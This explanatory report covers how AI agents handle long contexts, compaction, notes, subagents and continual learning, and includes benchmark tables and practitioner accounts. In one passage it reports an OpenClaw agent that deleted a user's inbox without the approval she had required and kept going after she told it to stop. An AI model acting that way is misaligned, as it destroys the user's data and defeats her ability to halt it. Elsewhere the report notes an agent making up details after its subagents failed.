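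Chen also edited the summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of cases when the summary left it out and in none when Chen put it back. Without compaction, it obeyed the rule throughout a record of 5,900 tokens, so the loss of the rule caused the violations, not the length of the record. Violations rose by 50 points for ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules against obviously harmful acts, which models tend to follow anyway.

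People have reported the same failure outside experiments. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent deleted the contents of her inbox, according to Fortune (2026). Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for approval. This had worked in a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and in Yue's words, quoted by Willison, "it lost my original instruction". Her explanation fits the experiments, but it doesn't account for why the agent also carried on after she sent new messages telling it to stop.

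A simple remedy is to add the instructions back each time the harness compacts the conversation. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the user's instructions and attach them to every summary, which preserved more than 90 percent of them. Chen copied the rule into the window after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Violations also did not increase when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses never compact. This is evidence against Anand's claim in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* (2026) that long jobs push even those rules out of memory. Anand's article opens with an imagined case and offers no data. Lost instructions are therefore mostly a fault in harnesses, which developers can fix without waiting for a better model.

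### Notes and searchable records

Zeng and colleagues compared several ways to manage a growing record on LOCA-bench. The table gives accuracy in environments of 128,000 tokens.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Delete old tool outputs | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
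| Show how much space is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Let the model write notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Let the model call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each figure comes from 75 runs and has a standard error of roughly 2 to 6 points, so the small differences could be due to chance. The test also provides little evidence about compaction for Gemini and GPT-5.2, because compaction began only at 200,000 tokens for them, and without it their records averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens, respectively.

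Calling tools from code is the only method with a clear gain for all three models. To search 200 products, for example, the model writes a short program that fetches every page and returns only the products that match. This keeps the other products out of the context window, and the program doesn't stop after the first page, as a model might. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 34.0 to 40.0 percent, or to 49.3 percent with Anthropic's own version of the method.

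Notes are files that the agent writes and can open later, so they survive when the harness clears the window. They raised accuracy by 9 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5.2, but lowered it by 3 for DeepSeek. An agent has to know what is worth writing down and correct notes that are no longer true. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents that only ever added notes did worse than agents with no memory once the facts had changed. Correcting notes matters even more when they have to last for weeks or months.

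A harness can also keep the full record outside the window and let the agent search it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested this by giving an agent a long document with twelve facts spread through it, to be read in pieces. An agent that relied on repeated summaries recalled 33 to 56 percent of the facts at the end, depending on how often it had compacted. One that could search the original pieces recalled about 95 percent.

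Salle and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they saved the full record to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. On the research papers, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same, and that of GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The different tasks may explain the different results. An agent answering a question about a particular fact knows what to search for, but nothing prompts an agent in the middle of a job to search for a rule it has forgotten. The agents in this study could also recover most of what they needed from their own files, which left little for the saved record to add.

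Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, gained both features with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model can carry notes from one window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for requirements or test results that its notes leave out. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. OpenAI has good reason to expect a benefit, because Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on what the harness carried over between moves. But OpenAI's launch page gives no measured gain, and the mixed results for saved records make it hard to guess how large the gain is.

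### Subagents and recursive language models

A main agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, which works in its own window and returns only the result. A subagent might read 50,000 tokens of log files and reply with one sentence about the cause of an error, adding only a few dozen tokens to the main agent's window. But the subagent starts with only the information the main agent gives it.

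On LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 34.0 percent of the runs with the plain harness and 26.7 percent with Anthropic's agent software, which encourages the model to use subagents. In some runs, Claude started many subagents to collect quizzes and assignments without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself with a fuller context window, and it eventually made up some of the details. With 75 runs, the 7-point difference could be chance, but the records show that delegating to subagents can fail in this way.

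A recursive language model keeps even the original input out of the context window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the input as a variable in a programming environment and tell the model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access it. The model then writes code to search the text or split it into pieces. The code can call a language model on each piece, store the answers and combine them. For a file of 400 invoices, the code could use a language model to answer the same question about each invoice, then compare the answers with a price list. The main model sees only a short extract of what the code prints.

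The table gives scores for GPT-5 on four tasks. Answering a BrowseComp-Plus question requires information from several of 1,000 documents. Answers in Oolong, the counting benchmark, depend on nearly every line of the input, and answers in Oolong-Pairs depend on nearly every pair of lines. In the last two rows, the calls go to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Method | Code questions (23K–4.2M tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6M–11M) | Oolong (131K) | Oolong-Pairs (32K) |
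|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, calls not allowed | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit into its context window. On that task and on the code questions, an ordinary coding agent did as well as the recursive model if the input was in a file, so the gain there comes from keeping the text outside the window, not from recursion. Recursion matters when the answer depends on the whole text. One level of recursive calls raised the score from 36 to 56 percent on Oolong and from 43.9 to 58.0 on Oolong-Pairs. A summary is nearly useless for such questions because it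 can't safely leave out any of the input.

The comparison puts compaction at a slight disadvantage because a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries. Oolong-Pairs also has only 20 questions. But its inputs fit easily into GPT-5's window, and GPT-5 still scored almost zero on its own, so window size doesn't explain the difference. At more than 50 points, the difference is also too large to be luck.

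Recursion doesn't always help. With Qwen3-Coder, one level of recursive calls lowered accuracy on the code questions from 66 to 56 percent. This model often writes code with syntax errors, and letting the called models write code too creates more chances for such errors.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the experiments with other models and found more failures. DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 found a planted fact every time on their own, but only 85 and 90 percent of the time as recursive models. On Oolong, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 to 60.0 percent, often because it returned a line of code instead of an answer. DeepSeek rose from 0 to 42.1 percent, but it had scored 0 mostly because it presented correct answers in the wrong format. Each figure comes from a single run of 20 questions, so only the large differences are reliable.

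DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a planted fact on its own, 89 seconds with one level of calls and 345 seconds with two. In one run with two levels, the model was asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the text, but it gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training data. That run took more than four minutes, and the model could have answered correctly by simply reading the text.

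## Keeping what was learned from one session to the next

Notes, saved records and subagents help an agent finish one job, but a human assistant who works for the same client for months also gets better at the work. People who say that models lack "human-scale" memory usually mean that models don't improve in this way. The phrase could also mean several other things, and by one measure models are already far ahead of people.

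### What "human scale" could mean

The phrase could refer to working memory, the information a person can keep in mind at one moment. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated its capacity at about four chunks, where a chunk is any unit the person already knows, such as a word or a familiar date. A million-token context window holds far more. People manage with so little because each chunk can call up stored knowledge. For example, a lawyer needs only one chunk for "the second contract", even if the contract runs to dozens of pages.

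It could also refer to how much text a person takes in at work. Suppose someone reads 250 words a minute for four hours a day on 230 days of the year:

250 × 60 × 4 × 230 = 13.8 million words

At 1.33 tokens per word, this is about 18 million tokens a year, enough to fill a million-token window 18 times. Each window holds about twelve and a half working days of reading.

This estimate counts everything a person reads, but nobody can recite more than a tiny part of what they read last year, whereas a context window holds every word. The estimate also leaves out everything people hear, see and try for themselves, which may teach them more than reading does. Much of an agent's window may be repeated files and outdated test results, so a million tokens can contain less new information than twelve days of a person's reading.

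After a year in a job, people remember much less than they have read, but what they remember is selective and lasting, and they correct it when things change. A human assistant forgets most of a client's emails but remembers that the client hates surprises. When the client changes suppliers, the assistant stops recommending the old one. A window of 18 million tokens could hold the whole year's reading word for word, but something would still have to pick out what matters and detect what is no longer true.

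### Why a deployed model does not learn

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes current models as having two powerful but unconnected forms of memory, the knowledge that training stores in the model's weights, or parameters, and the context window. Nothing in the window changes the weights. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

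Developers keep the weights fixed partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new overwrites what it learned before. A model with two weights shows how this happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. Training it to give 3 for the input (1, 0) changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3, because the second is multiplied by 0. The input (1, 1) then gives 4 instead of 2.

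Weights of 3 and −1 would get both answers right, and training on both examples together would find them. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old data with the new, but each update is then more expensive, and someone has to choose the data.

Fixed weights are also easier to control. If every user's feedback changed a shared model, malicious users could teach it to behave badly. Safety testing would be harder too, because the weights would keep changing after the developer had tested and released them. According to the publication Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that pre-release tests might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning.

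### What notes can and cannot replace

In a 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case that this is a serious limitation. He spent perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His main complaint was that they didn't improve with practice, as his human editors had.

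The models did improve within a session. After Patel rewrote several of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions for the next one became useful, but by the next session it had lost what it learned. He thought written summaries would preserve too little of it. Even in programming, Claude Code would often undo an improvement after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt and then sending in a new student with written notes on what went wrong. No beginner could play well just from reading the notes, however good they became. Some skills are hard to put into words, but the analogy exaggerates the problem, because a model isn't a beginner: it starts every session with everything it learned in training. It is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and gets notes on how the band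 plays.

How well notes can substitute for learning therefore depends on what the model has to learn. A preference such as "put the dates in bold" fits in one line. An editor's sense of which moments in an interview will appeal to an audience is harder to put in a note, but a harness could supply examples of earlier edits instead. A three-hour interview at 150 words a minute is about 36,000 tokens, so the raw and edited transcripts together take up about 72,000. A million-token window can hold 13 such pairs, or three months of weekly episodes. This may be enough to convey much of an editor's taste, but the model would have to process all of it again in every session.

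Programming is a favourable case because much of what a newcomer must learn is already written down. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model can get from reading a codebase what a person might take six months to learn. He said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Amodei's company sells that product, but his point is plausible. Patel replied that few other jobs have a written record as complete as a codebase.

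### Tests of memory across sessions

Chroma took its 306 questions about past chats from LongMemEval, a benchmark with 500 questions. Its chat histories are about 115,000 tokens long in one version and 1.5 million in another, according to *Mem2ActBench* (2026). *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) lists the five abilities the benchmark tests: finding a fact, combining several sessions, reasoning about time, using the latest version of a fact that has changed, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

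The shorter history is less than a day and a half of work at the reading rate above. It fits into the window of any leading model, so the test doesn't require a memory system. Chroma's finding that models did much better when given only the relevant tokens, about 300 of them, is therefore evidence about long inputs as much as about memory between sessions.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much longer test called BEAM. It has 100 artificial conversations, the longest of which run to 10 million tokens, or about six and a half months of reading at the same rate. Each conversation follows one simulated user through a planned story, whereas many earlier tests joined short chats by different people, which are easy to tell apart. The longest conversations use ten linked plans, which might cover preparing for a trip, the trip itself and the user's reflections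 afterwards. The plans include contradictions, changed facts and standing instructions for the model to deal with later.

Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. For nine of the abilities, a judge model checks the answer against a list of required points and gives each point 1, 0.5 or 0. The answer's score is the average of these, so an answer that covers one point fully, a second partly and a third not at all scores 0.5.

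Models with million-token windows did worse as the conversations grew longer, even when software retrieved relevant passages for them. Tavakoli and colleagues built a memory system that combines a searchable index of the conversation, the most recent exchanges and a running list of important facts. It improved average performance by 3.5 to 12.69 percent over the best alternative, depending on the model. Each part contributed, but the gains were modest for a system designed for this purpose.

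The results date from October 2025. Retrieval near a million tokens has since improved greatly, at least on MRCR, so newer models may lose much less accuracy up to that length. Models such as GPT-6.2 Astra still can't fit ten million tokens in their context windows, so they need some kind of external store for histories that long. Later work doesn't always test the hardest part of the benchmark. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026), for example, used 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens each.

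Questions about past conversations also make remembering easier than it is at work. *Mem2ActBench* points out that in most memory tests an explicit question tells the model what to look up. An assistant who is booking a trip has to realize, without a question, that the client once mentioned a bad back. Several tests from 2026 try to come closer to this:

- *Mem2ActBench* tests whether an agent can work out from earlier conversations the details it needs to use a tool correctly.
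- *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) requires answers that combine several sessions and avoid memories that no longer hold.
- *When Does Memory Help?* checks the final state of a simulated world, so an agent has to act on the latest information as well as recall it.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing knowledge of a job. Its 451 questions cover what a memory system should have retained from an agent's earlier work on particular websites, including the steps of a procedure and recurring pitfalls.

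A good score on such questions shows that a system can recover useful experience, but not that it gets better at a job. To measure improvement, a researcher could give an agent two series of 50 similar jobs, keeping its memory throughout one series and erasing it before each job in the other. If the agent learns from experience, the gap in performance between the two series should widen as the jobs go on. The Remote Labor Index can't measure this because its projects are unrelated, so the sharp rise in its scores in 2026 could have happened without any progress in learning on the job.

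### Could a longer window be enough?

Amodei thinks models may need little or no continual learning in the strict sense, because training gives them much broader knowledge than any person has and they also learn from what is in the context window. He says this in-context learning is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He says a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, which fits the estimate of twelve and a half working days. He thinks nothing prevents much longer windows and that the remaining problems are engineering ones.

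For the 80-layer model in the earlier example, the cache for a year's reading of 18 million tokens would take about 5.9 TB for a single user, equal to the memory of 74 graphics processors with 80 GB each. Reading it all with ordinary attention would take 324 times as many comparisons as reading a million tokens. Sparse or compressed attention would reduce these requirements but could lower accuracy. Amodei also attributes some of the accuracy lost on long inputs to training on shorter ones, which is consistent with An and colleagues' results.

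A more basic objection is that a context window, however long, doesn't change the model's weights. Byrnes (2026), in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, counts continual learning as "real" only if the system permanently adjusts its weights and becomes more competent the longer it runs. One example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate such a learner doesn't give it the same ability to learn. He also warns against concluding that language models are stupid or could never reach superintelligence.

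Byrnes has defended this view with a thought experiment in which a developer removes everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then puts several textbooks on the subject into its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on what the books teach. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the model has a fixed number of layers in which to work out both each time it produces a token. A student's brain would change over weeks of study, until sentences that had meant nothing became easy. The model could write itself notes, but it would have to interpret them with the same weights that were inadequate for the textbooks.

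The main reply is that written reasoning removes the limit on the number of steps. A model can work out one idea, write an explanation of it and build the next idea on that explanation. The keys and values it stores for the explanation then partly substitute for changed weights. Training could also reward a model for writing explanations that it can use later. The disagreement is about whether any text could explain a deep new idea well enough for a network with fixed weights to use it.

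Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. Claude Fable 5.2's solutions to open problems in physics show that models can go beyond published results, but they don't settle the matter, since they may have relied on concepts the model already had. The objection matters more for original science than for ordinary office work, because most jobs don't require developing a new branch of mathematics. Learning how a lawyer likes a chronology laid out, for example, takes only familiar concepts.

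### Updating the weights

The simplest way to change a model's weights after release is to retrain it often. The coding tool Cursor has updated its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. This improves the shared model for everyone but doesn't teach it what a particular client wants.

A cheaper method for individual clients is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and d columns, the adapted table is

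W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, the original table has about 67 million numbers and the addition has about 262,000, or 0.4 percent as many. Transformer's explainer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network produces an adapter directly from a document, without a separate training run.

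Larger changes might require a separate copy of all the weights for each customer, which is expensive to run because processors are efficient only when many conversations use the same weights at once. In August 2026, Patel estimated in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to run efficiently. A large company could generate that much traffic, but serving a single user might be over a hundred times less efficient. Personal adapters would largely avoid this problem if they could hold enough of what the model learns.

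Google researchers have proposed models whose weights change during use. Their Titans design adds a small memory network that updates itself when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly, so that new information doesn't immediately overwrite old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

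HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. Liu said a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher on Nested Learning, also doubted that the method was enough.

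Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, sees the difference between how people and models learn on the job as a matter of degree. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, can do something similar. He thought that models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. For Patel's transcripts and clips, he thought simple fine-tuning would probably be enough if a company offered an easy-to-use version. He also thought that, for most useful tasks, something other than the inability to learn on the job was limiting models.

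### How long it might take

In a 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied with even odds by the end of 2028, expecting AI to speed up the research. In February 2026, Amodei guessed that in one to three years a model could match a video editor with six months' experience. These dates partly reflect different standards. The model Amodei described could succeed by studying old edits and asking questions, while Patel's forecast requires AI to learn as naturally as a person does.

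In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel predicted that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He also argued that companies wouldn't pay to train models in skills such as using Excel if those models could soon learn them at work. But companies might still pay for this training, because teaching one model before release might be cheaper than having thousands of copies learn Excel separately.

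Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the current path of AI progress doesn't depend on solving continual learning. He expects larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from human learners in practice. Patel still maintained in his August 2026 essay that models could not perform whole jobs as well as people if they could carry over only written notes between sessions.

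Even if continual learning does require a new kind of model, the wait need not be long. Scott Alexander makes the general argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), which doesn't mention continual learning, though some of his readers made the connection. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years will probably last about as long again. The usual formula for the chance that it lasts more than t further years is

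P = a / (a + t)

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before the post, so the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years. The chance that it arrives within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25 percent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, and the chance that it arrives within about five years is 25 percent. Alexander adds that developers have little reason to look for a new approach while larger models keep improving, and that they could quickly give a promising one a lot of computing power.

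The calculation gives fair reason to doubt that a new paradigm must be decades away, but it is a crude forecast. The same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the next advance as important as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and that advance might not solve continual learning. But if continual learning needs only an advance on the scale of the reasoning methods that Alexander dates to 2024, the median wait is two years. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that the obstacle was more economic than technical, since each company would need its own version of the model and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one.

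## What people who work with the models report

People who use a model at work can judge whether it helps with tasks that no benchmark includes. Their reports are direct evidence about practical use, but many rest on impressions or on tests that nobody else can repeat. One of the most discussed reports came from Dean Valentine, co-founder of ZeroPath, a start-up that uses language models to search companies' code for security flaws.

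### A security start-up's flat results

In a March post, *On Recent AI Model Progress*, Valentine (2025) reported that ZeroPath's results on its own tests had nearly stopped improving. The firm began work on its product in June 2024 and soon afterwards switched parts of its service from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its results improved at once, because the new model made fewer basic mistakes and judged more accurately how serious each flaw was.

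Public benchmark scores kept rising over the following months, but ZeroPath's own scores hardly did. An update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that users nicknamed "3.6" brought a minor gain, and Claude 3.7 brought a smaller one. No other new model, including OpenAI's early reasoning models, made a significant difference. The product improved a lot, but through ordinary engineering. Most of the other AI start-up founders Valentine spoke to had the same experience in different industries.

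Valentine thought security work was a good test of general ability because the model has to navigate a codebase too large for its context window, infer what the program is meant to protect, and understand the code well enough to see where the protection fails. Security benchmarks at the time used isolated pieces of code or applications under a thousand lines.

The post gives three possible explanations. Developers might be cheating by training on test answers, which Valentine guessed was part of the explanation. The benchmarks might not track usefulness, because most resemble exams and don't test whether a model can recall what it learned half an hour earlier. Or the models might be capable enough but trained to sound clever. ZeroPath's customers already had more alerts than they could handle and wanted only those about flaws an attacker could exploit in a running service. Even when the prompt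 explained this, the models kept reporting "potential" problems that no attacker could use.

Nobody outside the firm can check its tests, and the post gives no scores. Valentine says the results had begun to saturate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the tests may have had little room left to show a gain. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because the firm's developers also didn't find noticeably more bugs with the newer models. ZeroPath hadn't tried GPT-4.5, which cost too much to use in the product. Another security tester saw the same pattern but suspected that OpenAI's reasoning models needed different prompts, which the tester's team had not yet worked out.

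When a reader asked whether progress had only slowed, Valentine replied that it had levelled off below the standard of a human professional. Seven or eight months of private results could support a claim that progress had slowed, but not one about where it would end.

### What happened to vulnerability finding

Models have since become much better at this work. The security company Forescout tested 50 of them in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. All completed its vulnerability research tasks, and half could write a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. A year earlier, 55 percent had failed at basic vulnerability research and 93 percent at writing exploits.

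The gains also extend to large, real codebases. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, February 2026) describes how an AI system found twelve flaws in the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Three of them dated from 1998 to 2000, and expert teams had missed them in over two decades of audits. The system also wrote five of the fixes that OpenSSL accepted. That month, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models could now find serious flaws at scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells such a model, but the flaws in OpenSSL are public and the project confirmed them.

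By November, a beginner could find a critical software flaw with free models. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two of them to find one in six hours, in a WordPress plugin on more than 40,000 sites. This shows that a beginner can succeed, but not how often, since a reporter who had found nothing would probably not have had a story.

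ZeroPath now argues that the harness matters more than the model (Walker, 2026, *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*). In late 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used ZeroPath and other AI scanners on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and the project fixed nearly 170 problems. Months later, a scanner built on Anthropic's Mythos model found only one new low-severity flaw in curl.

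The comparison can't support the headline. The project had removed nearly 170 problems from its code just before the Mythos scanner searched it, so there were fewer left to find. A fair test would run both scanners on the same earlier version of the code. ZeroPath also sells a harness, which gives it a reason to play down the model. Walker concedes that Mythos probably finds substantially more than earlier models.

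Other tests help separate the two influences. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* describes an experiment by Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software. Semgrep ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models in the same harness with the same tools, and gave them the exact files in which Mythos had found two flaws. No model identified either flaw in any trial, and the models mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed out the right function. This suggests that showing a model where to look helps little if it can't recognize the flaw.

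PentesterLab (2026) describes the opposite case. Leading models found one flaw only some of the time, and an autonomous agent missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A model running on a local computer found it every time, because its harness went through the whole codebase file by file. Almost every model recognized the flaw once it reached the right file. The failures therefore came from incomplete coverage, as with the LOCA-bench agent that stopped after the first 100 products. The simple harness removed this apparent weakness with large amounts of information, using 120 million tokens.

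Valentine's complaint about false alarms has held up better than the complaint about flat results. When ZeroPath showed Opus 4.6 single functions and asked whether they contained a flaw, the model found about 28.5 percent of the known flaws, raised a great many false alarms, and gave different answers from run to run.

False alarms are a much bigger problem in real use than on a test because most real code is sound. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10 percent of sound functions, an invented figure. On a test where half the functions have a flaw, about 74 percent of its alerts would be correct. In a codebase of 10,000 functions, of which 100 have a flaw, it would raise about 28 correct alerts and 990 false ones. Only about one alert in 36 would be correct, so a model that looked useful on the test could be of little use to ZeroPath's customers.

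### Checking a pessimist's predictions

In the same month that Valentine described past results, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, used similar impressions in *A Bear Case* (2025) to predict what would follow. Ruthenis expected models to keep improving, but in ways that had less and less to do with becoming generally smarter. On this view, a model can solve problems whose solutions are in its training data, as well as very similar ones. People overestimate it because they don't know what that data contains.

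Ruthenis predicted that longer reasoning would not "solve" mathematics, and that reports of AI producing innovations on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but this result is neither misleading nor cherry-picked.

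According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on October 6. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Formal proof checking catches such errors, which is one reason mathematics is easier to assess than most work.

Ruthenis also predicted that training models on tasks that can be checked automatically would not help much in fields where checking is hard. The sharp rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the finished work, counts against this. But companies may have trained their models on similar projects, so the rise doesn't show how far the improvement extends to unfamiliar work.

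The most relevant prediction here is about whether models can stay on course through a long job. Ruthenis wrote that they seemed as bad at this as in the days of GPT-3.5, and that coding agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough. Within a year, programmers' accounts had changed. Max Woolf, a programmer quoted by Willison, tried to break Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 with tasks that would have taken Woolf months, but the models kept completing them correctly. Woolf dates the jump to Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and admits to being frustrated that saying so sounds like hype. This reluctance makes Woolf's account a little more credible than an enthusiast's, though the tasks may also have suited the models.

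Ruthenis had allowed for this outcome, writing that if AI solved mathematics, the other predictions might no longer hold. In autumn 2026 Ruthenis still thought models lacked strategic competence. On this account, long tasks are hard when the model has to invent a new way of dividing up the problem and notice when it has drifted off course. Another sceptic in that discussion thought models had improved more at familiar kinds of task, and at using longer contexts without forgetting instructions, than at planning. If that is right, the use of long contexts, which many people said had stalled, is one of the abilities that improved.

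Some of the original forecasts aren't due yet, so evidence from 2026 can make them more or less plausible but can't settle them. Ruthenis expected language models to be useful tools by the 2030s, without replacing many workers outright, and expected a different approach to AI to arrive at an unknown date, probably in that decade.

### How well developers judge their own speed

Ruthenis argued that praise from users can mislead too, because a model with a more appealing personality can feel smarter. OpenAI's Deep Research tool impressed Ruthenis at first, but on closer reading Ruthenis found most of its output poor. This is a good reason to give less weight to reviews from a model's first week. Ruthenis's main example of the personality effect was the update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that update also brought a small gain on ZeroPath's tests, so personality was probably not the only thing that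 had improved.

METR compared impressions with measured times in a randomized trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, two of the models Valentine had written about.

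| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slowdown is 2 to 39 percent. The true slowdown could have been very small, but the 20 percent saving the developers believed in is far outside the interval.

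Several likely reasons involve context. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew many things about them that nobody had written down. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of their time reading and rejecting them. Developers new to a project know less about it and might have gained more from the same tools.

The trial is a strong reason to discount any unmeasured claim that AI saved someone time, but it doesn't show that complaints are more accurate than praise. A person who misjudges a change of 40 percent could just as easily miss a modest improvement between two models.

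METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. This time the ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals extend to a slowdown of 9 percent, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR considers the new data unreliable mainly because of self-selection. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

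In an invented example, a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 25 percent. If the developer keeps those five tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

Working with agents has also made time harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and turns to another while it runs can't easily say how long either took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much. The developers' refusal to work without AI reflects how useful they think it is, but they could be wrong, as the first trial showed.

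### What researchers at OpenAI delegate

OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at real tasks that its own researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) groups the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The table gives the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in, as The Rundown AI reports.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
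| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

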